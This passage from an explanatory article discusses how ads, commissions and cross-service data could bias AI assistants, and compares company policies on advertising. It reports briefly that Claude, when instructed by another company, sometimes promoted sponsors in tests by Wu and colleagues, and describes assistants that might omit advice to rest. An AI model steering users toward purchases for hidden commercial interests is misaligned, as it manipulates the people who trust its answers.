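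Commissions give the operator a reason to recommend a purchase, although they may look safer than ads because the operator earns nothing until the user buys something. If every shoe shop paid the same rate, the operator would have no reason to favour one brand, but it would still earn money if a runner bought shoes and nothing if the runner rested for a week. A label on the shoes wouldn't show that the assistant had left out advice to rest. Commissions are becoming easier to collect, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have all built ways to buy products through their assistants, as Qiu and Mei report.

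Money from other products can also influence an assistant that shows no ads. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on its other services. The chat would contain nothing to label, and a user who asked about their knee might connect that question with a shoe ad on Instagram only by chance. Public funding would remove the advertisers, but an assistant that depended on government money would raise similar doubts about its answers on politics.

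### Where the companies stand

OpenAI's case for ads is that they help keep ChatGPT free. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, thinks the number of subscribers could quadruple but will always be a minority of users. The model by Ji and colleagues supports the basic argument, because in it the people who gain from ads are those who would pay little or nothing. Free access is also easy to undervalue when the alternative costs $240 a year and the user has nobody else to ask about a knee problem.

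So far, though, ads pay for only a small part of this. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, twenty times the ads' run rate in August 2026. OpenAI also offered the free plan for more than three years without ads. Its argument is therefore mainly about the future, when ads might pay for better models and higher limits for free users. The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI published how much of its ad revenue it spends on these improvements.

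Anthropic has taken the opposite position, setting out its case against ads in an essay on 4 February 2026 and following it with a Super Bowl campaign, according to Digital Applied (2026). As Qiu and Mei summarise the policy, Claude will show no sponsored links beside its conversations, advertisers won't influence its answers, and it won't include placements for other companies' products that users didn't request. The economic argument for such a policy is strong, because users can't see whether an operator resists pressure from its advertisers, and an operator without advertisers doesn't face that pressure. People also tell an assistant about their health, debts and relationships, often without knowing where the conversation will lead, so a rule that keeps ads out of sensitive conversations will sometimes fail.

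The policy disadvantages people who can't pay, because without ads Anthropic has to fund free use of Claude from its other income and has less reason to make the free plan generous. A company that never had a large advertising business also loses less money by giving up ads, and the decision helps it win customers from one that does have such a business. These are reasons to judge the policy by what Anthropic does over several years, though they don't make the argument wrong. The promise also covers only Anthropic's own service. Another company can build on Claude and instruct it to promote sponsors, and Claude sometimes did so in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

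The other large companies' policies were somewhere in between when Qiu and Mei reviewed them. Google showed ads with its AI Overviews to all users by default, but they found no official description of an ad product in its separate Gemini app. Microsoft used the whole conversation to choose Copilot's ads. Perplexity, which had tested ads in 2024, let people buy products in its answers but said that advertisers couldn't pay to be included.

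These promises differ in how easily users can check them. Anyone who saw a sponsored link beside a conversation with Claude would know that Anthropic had broken its word. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers is much harder to check. Anthropic also makes that promise, and users can't check it either, but Anthropic has less to gain by breaking it because it has no ads to sell.
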